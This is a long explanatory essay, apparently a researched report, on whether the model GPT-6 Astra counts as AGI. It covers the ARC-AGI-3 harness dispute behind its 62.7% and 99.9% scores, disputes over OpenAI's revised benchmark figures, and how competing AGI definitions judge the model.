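Its response to Astra was generous compared with the reactions in the chess story. It called the result a "material milestone" and reported that it had been wrong to expect AI to need more actions than people even when AI could finish a game. With the adapter and at its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. Donkers was also wrong, or at least too confident. He had doubted that a big laboratory would solve ARC-AGI-3 with money and computing power, and expected the solution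 to require a completely new kind of system.

This result also changes the basis for the foundation's refusal to call Astra AGI. The foundation's definition requires a system to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Measured by the number of actions, Astra learned these games at least as efficiently as people did. It was much less efficient by cost, since its best run came to about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses. But Chollet's theory doesn't count computation, so on his own terms the main question left is whether Astra can learn *any* skill, and a few dozen small games aren't enough to settle that.

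### ARC-AGI-4

The next version, ARC-AGI-4, is supposed to test one of the missing skills. Faisal reports that the foundation hopes to launch it in the first quarter of 2027 and that it will focus on an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas and not just the application of known ones. In September, ARC Prize wrote that it was considering how to test "open-ended innovation" and recursive self-improvement, in which AI makes better AI.

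Recursive self-improvement isn't easy for ordinary people, since hardly any of them could improve an AI system. Invention is more promising because it has an everyday form, such as using a coin as a screwdriver or making up a game for two bored children with only a sock. A test made of small inventions like these could still be easy for most people. The designers would also have to decide how to mark it. An ARC grid is either right or wrong, and a program can count the moves in a game, but "invent a game with a sock" has no single correct answer. Human judges could rate the answers, but they would be less consistent than a program and might prefer familiar kinds of ideas.

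The other kind of invention changes a science. In December 2025 the foundation wrote that machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still science fiction. Within a year, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859. Faisal reports that the foundation mentioned this proof in its 2026 results as an example of AI working exhaustively through a problem that people had already formalised. Solving a problem is different from thinking of one worth solving. But "exhaustively" is close to how people described Deep Blue, and almost nobody can do the kind of work the foundation is now discounting.

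A test of this second kind fits the foundation's definition of AGI but not Chollet's stopping rule. The definition covers any skill that a human can acquire, so a test can reasonably ask whether a machine can learn to invent as the best scientists do. The rule is about what regular people find easy, so a task that nearly everyone fails isn't evidence of a gap between them and AI. If ARC-AGI-4 is hard for ordinary people, the critics will have a much better case than they had against ARC-AGI-2 or ARC-AGI-3, because the foundation will have raised the standard of comparison from a member of the public to a gifted inventor. The scores of its human testers will be the best evidence of whether it has.

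## How did one model score both 62.7% and 99.9% on the same test?

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the 55 semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. The model, games and scoring formula were the same. The harnesses differed in how much of its earlier thinking Astra could use when choosing its next move.

### What Astra could remember between moves

A language model retains nothing from one request to the next. Every move in ARC-AGI-3 is a new request, so the harness has to resend any information the model needs about the game so far. Astra also reasons in hidden text before it answers, and the two harnesses treat that text differently.

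With the standard harness, a move goes roughly like this:

1. The harness sends the current grid, a record of earlier moves and the notes that the model chose to keep.
2. The model reasons about the game, picks an action and writes any new notes.
3. The harness carries out the action and discards the hidden reasoning.
4. Once the record passes 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest messages.

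Suppose Astra works out on move 12 that a yellow switch opens a door, but only while a blue block touches the wall. It records only "yellow opens door". If the door stays shut on move 30, Astra has to work out the blue block condition again, and every extra move lowers its score.

The provider adapter changes steps 3 and 4. It preserves the hidden reasoning, so on move 30 Astra can still use its reasoning from move 12. When the conversation gets too long, the adapter uses compaction, which replaces the older material with a summary. Neither change gives the model any information about the games.

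ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
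| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Reasoning effort hardly matters with the adapter. TNW pointed out that Astra using the adapter with reasoning switched off still beat its best standard result by 34 points. With the standard harness, more reasoning helps a lot, presumably because the model has to make sense of the game again on every move. Oddly, Astra scored 35.2 percent on the standard harness with no reasoning, twice its score at low effort, possibly because it then does more of its thinking in the visible notes, which that harness keeps.

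Astra scored higher with the adapter and was also more efficient. On the games it solved with both harnesses, it used 49 percent fewer tokens with the adapter and finished in less than a third of the time.

Astra must have left most games unfinished without the adapter, although a system could in principle score 63 percent by finishing every level with about a quarter more actions than the human baseline. Six effort levels on 80 public and semi-private games make 480 attempts, if ARC Prize ran them all. Astra solved nearly all of them with the adapter, but only 167 under both harnesses.

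In the adapter run at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, described this in OpenAI's launch post as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

OpenAI has estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester would score 48 percent on the public games. If that is right, Astra probably plays better than an ordinary person even with the standard harness, because it scored 62.7 percent on harder games.

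### The dispute in July

OpenAI and ARC Prize had already argued about memory in the case of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, a study of two weaker models' errors, prompted OpenAI's researchers to examine Sol's attempts. Sol's official score of 7.8 percent puzzled them because the model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, and beaten the video game *Pokémon FireRed*.

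OpenAI published its explanation on July 29 in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Sol thought for a long time before each action but made little progress, because the harness kept discarding its plans and eventually its record of past moves too. The researchers turned on retained reasoning and compaction, two settings in OpenAI's API, the service developers use to run its models. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

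Sol's 38.3 percent doesn't show that it was ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2 percent. News coverage compared the two scores, as in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, but official scores come from the semi-private games, which are harder. With the same harness, Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games and 7.8 percent on the semi-private ones.

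François Chollet replied that he ruled out harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or that contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general-purpose settings that weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that all API users can turn on. OpenAI's two settings meet those conditions, and The Decoder took his answer as a concession that the official score had put Sol at a disadvantage.

This is compatible with Chollet's earlier reply to critics of the test, though it may look like a retreat. He had said that models do well only when people build elaborate scaffolding around them, and that the intelligence lies in the scaffolding. According to eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*, his point was that a true AGI would need no human in the loop. A prompt that explains how to explore a grid game contains someone's insight into grid games, but a setting that saves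 the model's own reasoning doesn't.

### Identical conditions or realistic ones?

ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a minimal interface that is the same for every company's model, so one model can't beat another because its maker wrote clever software for it. The harness also supplies all the information needed to solve each game and lets the model decide what to write down. A generally intelligent system ought to be able to make that decision well, and Astra's attempts were impressive. In one game, it recorded the level, the position of a rotating hub and the lengths of several moving parts in one line of shorthand it had invented.

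OpenAI says its models learn in training to build on their earlier reasoning, and that they work this way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. Taking that reasoning away tests them under conditions that few users encounter. It may also affect some companies' models more than others, so applying the same rules to every model doesn't necessarily make the test fair. The Decoder reports a disagreement over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of API, without features that Anthropic's API already offered.

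OpenAI has the better argument when the comparison is with people, because human testers could remember their reasons from one key press to the next. The adapter gives Astra something closer to that memory.

ARC Prize has the better argument for comparing companies. If each provider brings its own adapter, a difference in scores could come from the model or from the quality of the summaries. Chollet acknowledged "a potential parity issue" but was willing to accept it as long as the settings and costs were clearly reported. ARC Prize now publishes both results for this reason. The standard result also leaves more room to measure improvement on Astra, which already scores close to the maximum with the adapter.

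### Is it the model that would be AGI, or the whole system?

The same model scored 62.7 percent when it had to rely on its own notes and 99.9 percent when it used OpenAI's memory features. OpenAI sells those features too, and TNW notes that any developer can use them, so TNW is not quite right to say that "an assembled system" earned the higher score while "the thing on sale is a model".

Deciding how much software to count is the harder problem. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find its way, then others to handle combat, predict the guards' patrols, and check its predictions against what happened on the screen. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of a model and its tools.

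Other developers have reached near-perfect scores like Astra's with their own software. According to TNW, Nvidia built a harness that Opus 5 used to clear every level. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, reached 99.95 percent with a harness that stores the game's history in an external log and lets the model look up what it needs. It is therefore hard to judge a model by a near-perfect score without knowing what the software around it contributed.

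"AGI" should probably describe a system. The foundation's definition refers to a system's ability to acquire skills, and people use their memory when we judge their intelligence. But there has to be a limit, or a team of engineers could solve each new task and credit the system. A reasonable limit is that the same setup must carry over to the next unfamiliar task without anyone adapting it. Retained reasoning, compaction, and tools that a model writes without being told to all meet that condition, but instructions for playing grid games don't.

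By this standard, 99.9 percent is the right figure for how well Astra plays these games. Anyone arguing that Astra isn't AGI needs a reason other than its score, such as ARC Prize's point that the games are far simpler than the real world.

Neither harness can show how Astra became so good at the games. OpenAI says in a footnote to the score that its two changes "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3", but this covers only the settings, not what Astra practised on during training.

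### What people did with the two numbers

OpenAI put the 99.9 percent in the first paragraph of its launch post and didn't mention the 62.7 percent. The table of results lists Astra's score next to 7.8 percent for Sol and 30.2 percent for Opus 5, both from the standard harness. The footnote explains that Astra ran with different settings but doesn't mention that the other two models used the standard ones.

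Hacker News commenter intenex quoted a launch-day footnote in which OpenAI estimated that Sol would score about 30 percent with Astra's harness. A week later, the footnote did not include that estimate. Going from 30 to 99.9 percent would still be a large improvement, so OpenAI had little to lose by printing the fairer comparison.

intenex called the scorecard "extremely misleading" but nevertheless concluded that Astra was probably "effectively AGI", because it had beaten the most famous benchmark designed to measure progress towards AGI. TNW wrote that OpenAI had declared the AGI era on the strength of the same score. OpenAI didn't make that argument in its post, and Brockman had pointed to computer use when he welcomed reporters to the new era.

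ARC Prize published both scores the same day. It described Astra as "meaningful progress towards generalization" and added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Mike Knoop, its co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Neither Knoop nor ARC Prize said that Astra is *not* AGI. That stronger claim would have needed its own evidence, such as a list of skills that people can learn and Astra can't.

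In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) also called the result impressive but not proof of AGI. He felt vindicated because he had argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and ARC Prize describes Astra's notes as such models. He thought the key question was how robust this ability is, and he expected plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

Journalists presented the same results differently. On launch day, Buntz (2026) led with the lower score in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. EconoTimes gave both scores equal weight in *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* and noted that neither shows whether Astra meets the Charter's definition, which is about paid work.

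Chollet said the result had changed his expectations. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, he had guessed that a leading model would need about a year to saturate it, depending on how much developers targeted it. Astra took roughly half that time. In a post that other commenters in the Hacker News thread quoted, he wrote that the progress "happened about 2x faster than I anticipated" and that its speed "will surprise a lot of people".

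Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) ("GPT-6 Astra scrambles benchmarks, but speeds up AGI forecast") reported that he had brought forward his AGI forecast. The quoted passage is only about the benchmark and gives no date for AGI. Someone who expects faster progress will probably also expect AGI sooner, but how much sooner depends on what is still missing.

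### Changes to the published figures

OpenAI's figures also moved around on launch day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch post, which OpenAI had published shortly after 2 p.m., withdrawn and then put back. The company would not disclose why it had withdrawn the post, but said that the reason had nothing to do with the scores. Several of the changes had disappeared again by September 10:

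| Figure | First copy, September 3 | Later that day | September 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Sol's hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4, a hard mathematics test | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| Sol on FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Sol on OpenAI's own version of ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

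Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 had changed even earlier, from 98.6 percent in the draft that journalists received before the launch. Forlini gives the published figure as 99.99 percent, though copies of the post from the following days show 99.9. The draft figure matches what ARC Prize measured at maximum effort, so OpenAI may have switched to the run with the highest score, since its stated policy is to report the best result at any effort. But scores with the adapter don't rise steadily with effort, so the extra 1.3 points may be little more than luck.

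OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy suspected "benchmaxxing", the practice of rerunning tests under different conditions to get higher scores. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised, because the model version, settings and grading often keep changing until the last days before a launch. He would like companies to state what changed whenever they revise a score.

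Not every edit helped Astra, since the edits also raised two of Anthropic's scores on a health benchmark. The reversals look more like confusion than a plan to inflate the results. Still, the post showed the halved hallucination rate when most people could first open it.

Sol's ExploitBench score raises the same question about test conditions as ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI first told Forlini that the 11.5 percent came from a level of reasoning that Sol's customers can't buy. By September 10 it had restored the 5.5 percent and added a footnote that instead attributed the lower score to a 300-turn limit that real customers wouldn't face. OpenAI thus used the benchmark's own limit for the score in the table and put the more realistic score in a footnote. For ARC-AGI-3, it used the realistic conditions for Astra but the benchmark's for Sol.

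## What do other definitions say about the same systems?

Astra's 99.9 percent score measures how well it learns small games. Other researchers define AGI by a system's rank among skilled adults, by its results across a range of mental abilities, or simply by its ability to use language. AGI arrived years ago under one of these definitions, but nobody has run the tests needed to decide whether it has arrived under several others.

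### Google DeepMind's levels

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, from 2023, rates a system on its generality, meaning the range of tasks it can do, and on its performance, meaning how well it does them compared with people. There are six levels of performance:

| Level | Name | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | – |
| 1 | Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2 | Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
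| 3 | Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4 | Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5 | Superhuman | Better than everyone |

A competent AGI has to reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults at most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills and judging its own answers. "Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question, so a system that translates from French is compared with people who speak French. The same levels apply to narrow systems. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces ratings that class the voice assistants Siri and Alexa as competent narrow AI.

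DeepMind grades autonomy separately from capability, so a competent AGI could be a tool that works only when someone asks it to. OpenAI's Charter, which defines AGI as highly autonomous, would exclude such a tool.

In 2023, DeepMind rated leading chatbots such as ChatGPT as emerging AGI and rated no system as competent AGI. The 2025 update of its paper reached the same conclusion, according to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*. DeepMind doesn't seem to have rated any model since then, including Astra.

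DeepMind's names for the levels are a little misleading. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that "competent AGI" matches what most people had meant by AGI, but the name of the level below it, level 1, also contains "AGI". A company with a level 1 model could therefore announce that it had built AGI and cite DeepMind in support.

The percentiles are also hard to measure. To find out whether a system drafts contracts as well as the median skilled adult, testers need a representative sample of people who can draft contracts, and they need a new sample for each additional skill. Fletcher and Khan add that the scheme does not specify which tasks should count or how to choose among them.

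### Ten mental abilities, ten points each

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. The 33 authors include Gary Marcus and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. They start from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological model that sorts human abilities into broad groups and that most modern intelligence tests follow. They chose ten abilities and gave each a maximum of 10 points, because they wanted to reward breadth:

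| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understand a long passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer an unstated rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Keep track of a changing list of digits | 2 | 4 |
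| Long-term memory storage | Keep applying a user's correction over time | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recall facts without making any up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Spot what is wrong in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Keep to a musical beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Find a target quickly in a page of text | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Only a score of 100 percent counts as AGI. This standard is higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests, because it requires mastery of every ability on the list, including keeping a beat, which many people with degrees can't do.

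*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the list with a standard set of 16 broad human abilities and finds that six are missing, including smell, touch, physical coordination and specialist knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues left these out on purpose because they wanted to measure the mind rather than sensors or limbs, and they weren't trying to measure economic value. A system could therefore score 100 percent without knowing how to do an accountant's job.

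GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, which its total doesn't show. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90 percent but no ability to store new memories would have a kind of "amnesia", so they recommend publishing all ten scores. They also think looking things up in a database is no substitute for memory. OpenAI's adapter lets Astra keep its reasoning from one move to the next, but Astra would still earn few of the points for memory storage unless, a week later, it could use what it had learned.

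*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the averaging itself. In people, an extreme weakness in one ability usually impairs everything else, so a strong score elsewhere shouldn't make up for it. The paper compares the totals that result from different values of an exponent, *p*. If each of the ten scores *s* is a fraction between 0 and 1, the usual formula for such a mean is:

Total = [ (s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10 ]^(1/p)

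When *p* is 1, the total is the ordinary average of the ten scores. Lower values give the weak scores more influence. At *p* = 0.5, GPT-5's total falls from 57 to 49 percent and GPT-4's from 27 to 15 percent. As *p* approaches 0, the total approaches the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of all ten scores. A single score of zero makes that mean zero, and GPT-5 has at least one. Its total can therefore be anywhere from 57 percent to zero depending on *p*, and no experiment can show which value of *p* is right.

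The geometric mean also has problems. A system with nine perfect scores and a zero for memory gets 0 percent, but raising the memory score to 1 percent lifts the total to 63 percent. Hardly anyone would think such a small gain in memory made that much difference.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are also a choice. If memory storage were worth 30 points and the other nine abilities split the remaining 70 equally, GPT-5 would score 44 percent.

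*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises a more basic objection. Psychologists have spent a century checking what such tests measure in people, but that work doesn't show that the tests measure the same abilities in a machine.

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website. Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 with suitable software would do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100 percent. Anyone could check his guess, because the definition consists of task descriptions and its creators invite others to do their own grading.

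### A profile instead of a total

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Shane Legg co-wrote, gives no total score. It divides thinking into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generating outputs such as speech or actions, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several of the basic ones.

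Their procedure has three stages:

1. Testers give the system many unpublished tasks for each faculty, and an independent group checks both the tasks and the results.
2. A large sample of adults does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent the population but include only people who have at least finished secondary school.
3. For each faculty, the testers work out what percentage of these people the system beats.

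Burnell and colleagues say that a system that beats the median person at all ten faculties matches at least half of the sample. This description makes the standard sound easier to meet than it is, because most people are below the median at something. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median at all ten. People who are good at one tend to be good at others, so the true share is larger, but it must still be well below half. A system that met this standard would be more well-rounded than the typical person, who is Legg's standard for minimal AGI.

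Burnell and colleagues would test a whole system, including its built-in tools, so they would probably accept Astra's adapter. They admit that this makes a model's intelligence depend on its harness, which they compare to saying that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the web during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures how well it searches.

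Nobody has published a profile of a real system using this method. The paper's examples are hypothetical, and there are few good tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. When Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, they also launched a public competition to create the missing tests.

### The case that AGI already exists

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay that the language models of the time were already AGI. According to Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Agüera y Arcas treats generality and intelligence as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

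Developers trained these models on one task, predicting the next word, but doing it well takes a lot of knowledge about the world. To predict the last word of a detective story, for instance, a model may need to work out who the murderer is. Agüera y Arcas therefore suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it can go on to do almost any other task.

People can reason without language. Some people with brain damage can no longer speak or understand words but can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning are not separate in language models, and that the models can use other software for tasks they do poorly.

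Two of the researchers who first popularised the term disagree. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be much more compact than a human being, and would learn and reason better than people after reading far less. His complaint, much like Chollet's, is about efficiency, and Agüera y Arcas could accept it and still call the models general. Ben Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it did only things he could do himself, though faster. He also thinks it lacks a creative spark. If his first remark held for people in many professions, it would be a fairly good argument that Astra *is* AGI.

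Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, wrote his essay before Astra came out, in reply to people who were calling earlier models AGI. He listed things that AI did worse than almost everyone, such as running a project for more than a couple of days, navigating visually, and dealing with people who were trying to cheat it. He added that the best models couldn't finish a children's *Pokémon* game, but GPT-5.6 Sol had finished one by July 2026. Lists like this need regular checking because their examples go out of date within months.

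Todd also argues that a system able to do nearly everything people can might take over AI research or add to the labour force like a new population of workers. If people call today's systems AGI and see life go on much as before, they may conclude that AGI isn't a big deal. This is a good reason to be careful with the word, but it isn't evidence about what today's systems can do.

### The case against "general"

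*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that AGI is the wrong goal. Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer, is one of its four authors. They argue that even people aren't general, because evolution made us good at what our survival required, such as walking and recognising faces, and we overlook other tasks because we can't do them. In their example, Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, is bad at chess compared with an ordinary chess program, and we call him good only because other people are worse.

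They propose aiming instead for "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI), which can "learn to exceed humans at anything important that we can do" and can also do useful things that people can't. They would judge a system by how quickly it picks up a new task. They expect specialised systems to outperform general ones, partly because of the "no free lunch" theorem in machine learning, which shows that no single learning method works best on every possible problem.

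Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had already objected that this line of thought confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argued that a human brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

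That reply works against universal intelligence, but "general" ordinarily means something weaker. We call a doctor a general practitioner even though she can't do heart surgery. Most of the possible problems that the "no free lunch" theorem covers are meaningless jumbles that no one will ever need to solve, so the theorem doesn't rule out a system that is good at most of the problems people actually have.

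Goldfeder and colleagues reject rival definitions if they are unachievable, inconsistent or impossible to assess. Their table of failures lists the Charter's definition as both inconsistent and impossible to assess, the latter because the list of economically valuable tasks keeps growing. Their own alternative, SAI, has the same fault because the list of important tasks also keeps growing. They find only one fault in Chollet's definition, which is that it uses "general" for something limited. Like him, they care most about how fast a system learns, so they disagree with him mainly about the word "general".

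### GPT-6 Astra under seven definitions

A week after Astra's launch, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared the model's results with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. It found no generally accepted test for AGI and noted that many of the proposed abilities hadn't been tested on Astra.

It also warned against crediting Astra with other systems' work. Around the same time, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had produced the proposed proof, and OpenAI used Astra only to formalise and verify it.

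The table below applies the definitions to GPT-6 Astra, because there is more public evidence about it than about the models that followed in November. Most of the verdicts are inferences, since hardly any of the people who proposed these definitions have judged Astra themselves.

| Definition | What it counts | Verdict on Astra | Evidence | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's Levels of AGI | Rank among skilled adults, over many tasks | At least emerging AGI; competent AGI undecided | DeepMind gave much weaker models the "emerging" rating; Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | Percentiles for most non-physical tasks |
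| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten mental abilities | Probably not AGI | GPT-5 scored 57%, with zero for memory storage; Astra doesn't seem to carry lessons from one task to the next | A score for Astra |
| Burnell and colleagues | Ten faculties, compared with adults who finished secondary school | None | None that follows their procedure | Tests for several faculties, and the human results |
| OpenAI's Charter | Paid work | Not shown to be AGI | Astra beats its predecessor on most tests of professional work | A comparison with workers in most jobs, including physical ones |
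| ARC Prize Foundation | Efficient learning of any skill a person can acquire | Not shown to be AGI | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness | Results for skills other than small games |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Open-ended ability through language | AGI, like the models of 2023 | Astra can attempt almost any task that someone can put into words | None |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | Learning any important task better than people do | Not shown to be SAI | Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels | A list of important tasks, with results |

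Astra most clearly falls short of AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, because it requires full marks in everything and memory is a known weakness. Huxiu reports that Astra discards the shorthand it invents after using it and can't build on it in later tasks. OpenAI could still overturn this verdict by giving Astra a working long-term memory.

The Charter also requires systems to be highly autonomous, and the evidence on that is mixed. Huxiu credits Astra with working alone for days on tasks that span several occupations. But it also describes an AI that ran a small shop in San Francisco by itself, fell behind on the rent, approved every request for leave and lost $62,000 in four months. Most of those losses must have come before Astra's release, so a newer model might do better.

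Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported in October that outside researchers attributed Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation rather than general intelligence. If they are right, the evidence in several rows is weaker than it looks. But the objection doesn't fit the ARC-AGI-3 result very well, because the adapter changed what Astra could remember and added no advice about the games.

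### One claim under several definitions

In June 2026, J. E. Aguilera Briones published a more formal comparison, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, which the table above partly resembles. It presents a method called DAF-AGI for judging whether a definition could serve as a public standard. The method sorts definitions into families by what they count as an achievement. It then rates one example from each family as high, partial or low on five criteria:

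- whether people could agree on the result of a test
- whether the definition requires breadth
- whether it says if autonomy matters
- whether it specifies whom or what to compare the system with
- whether the rule stays the same over time

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who profits from a verdict, who certifies it and who may change the rule.

For each family, Aguilera Briones then tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

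| Family | Example | Result for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Beating people at a chosen set of tasks | Certified, if one accepts the set of tasks |
| Economic | OpenAI's Charter | Undecided without evidence that AI is replacing workers |
| Levels | DeepMind's Levels of AGI | Emerging AGI only |
| Psychological tests | Hendrycks and colleagues | Not certified |
| Learning efficiency | Chollet and ARC-AGI | Not certified |
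| Refusal to define AGI | The view that no single definition is possible or desirable | No verdict |

The claim held only under the performance family of definitions, which was rated lowest: four of its five ratings were low. People who use this kind of definition can choose the tasks after seeing what the system does well.

The claim is about performance on tasks, so it was unlikely to hold under a definition that measures something else. Hendrycks and colleagues use the phrase "well-educated adult" to mean parity across all ten abilities, while in the claim it refers to victories on selected tasks. Someone who hears the claim may therefore imagine a machine that matches an educated person in general, which the evidence for it doesn't show.

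The study has important limits, most of which it states. Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, sorted them, did the ratings and wrote the claim, which no one had made in exactly those words. Nobody has yet checked whether a second person would give the same ratings. Sorting the definitions another way led to a similar result, but Aguilera Briones designed both methods.

The evidence also dates from 2024 and 2025. The verdict under the learning-efficiency definition relied on the best contest entry of 2025 scoring 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The 2026 winner scored 91.25 percent, so that reason no longer holds. The ARC Prize Foundation's remaining reason for not calling Astra AGI is the narrow scope of its games.

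### Cut-offs and measurements

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that calling a system AGI is meaningless until someone has specified the kinds of task, how often each kind comes up, how to measure success, and what resources the system may use. ARC-AGI-3 shows why resources matter, since Astra's score depended on how much it was allowed to remember.

Majumdar also proves that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can change whether a system counts as AGI. Suppose that AGI requires success on 95 percent of tasks, and that a system can do everything except make phone calls. The system is AGI if phone calls make up 5 percent of the tasks, but not if they make up 6 percent. Majumdar also shows that no computer program can certify AGI correctly in every case. This limit matters less in practice, because testing software is worthwhile even though no program can find every bug in other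 programs.

Some disagreements about Astra are about where to put the cut-off. Agüera y Arcas and the DeepMind researchers both treat generality and performance as separate dimensions, but he accepts a general system at the lowest performance level as AGI, while they reserve the usual meaning of the term for the next level up. Hendrycks and colleagues require 100 percent, but GPT-5 would have counted as AGI in 2025 if the cut-off were 50 percent. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and decided that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality, though seven or nine would have been just as reasonable a cut-off.

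The definitions give different verdicts because they measure different things, and changing a cut-off can't reconcile them. If the ARC Prize Foundation accepted 60 percent on ARC-AGI-3 as proof of AGI, Astra would pass with either harness, but OpenAI still wouldn't know whether Astra outperforms nurses and accountants. Passing a test of small games or single office tasks also wouldn't show much about long-term memory, because neither kind of test has to involve it.

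The Charter's definition depends on both a measure, "economically valuable work", and a cut-off, "most". It doesn't specify how reliable the work must be, which can matter more than either. According to Huxiu, Astra can work independently for about 12 hours at a 50 percent success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80 percent.

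## Is the dispute over AGI's arrival about words or about facts?

Two people can agree on everything Astra can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal when it arises only because people disagree about what a word means. He borrows an example from William James, in which a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the trunk is always between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Everyone agrees on where the man and the squirrel went, so once they separate the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

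### Banning the word

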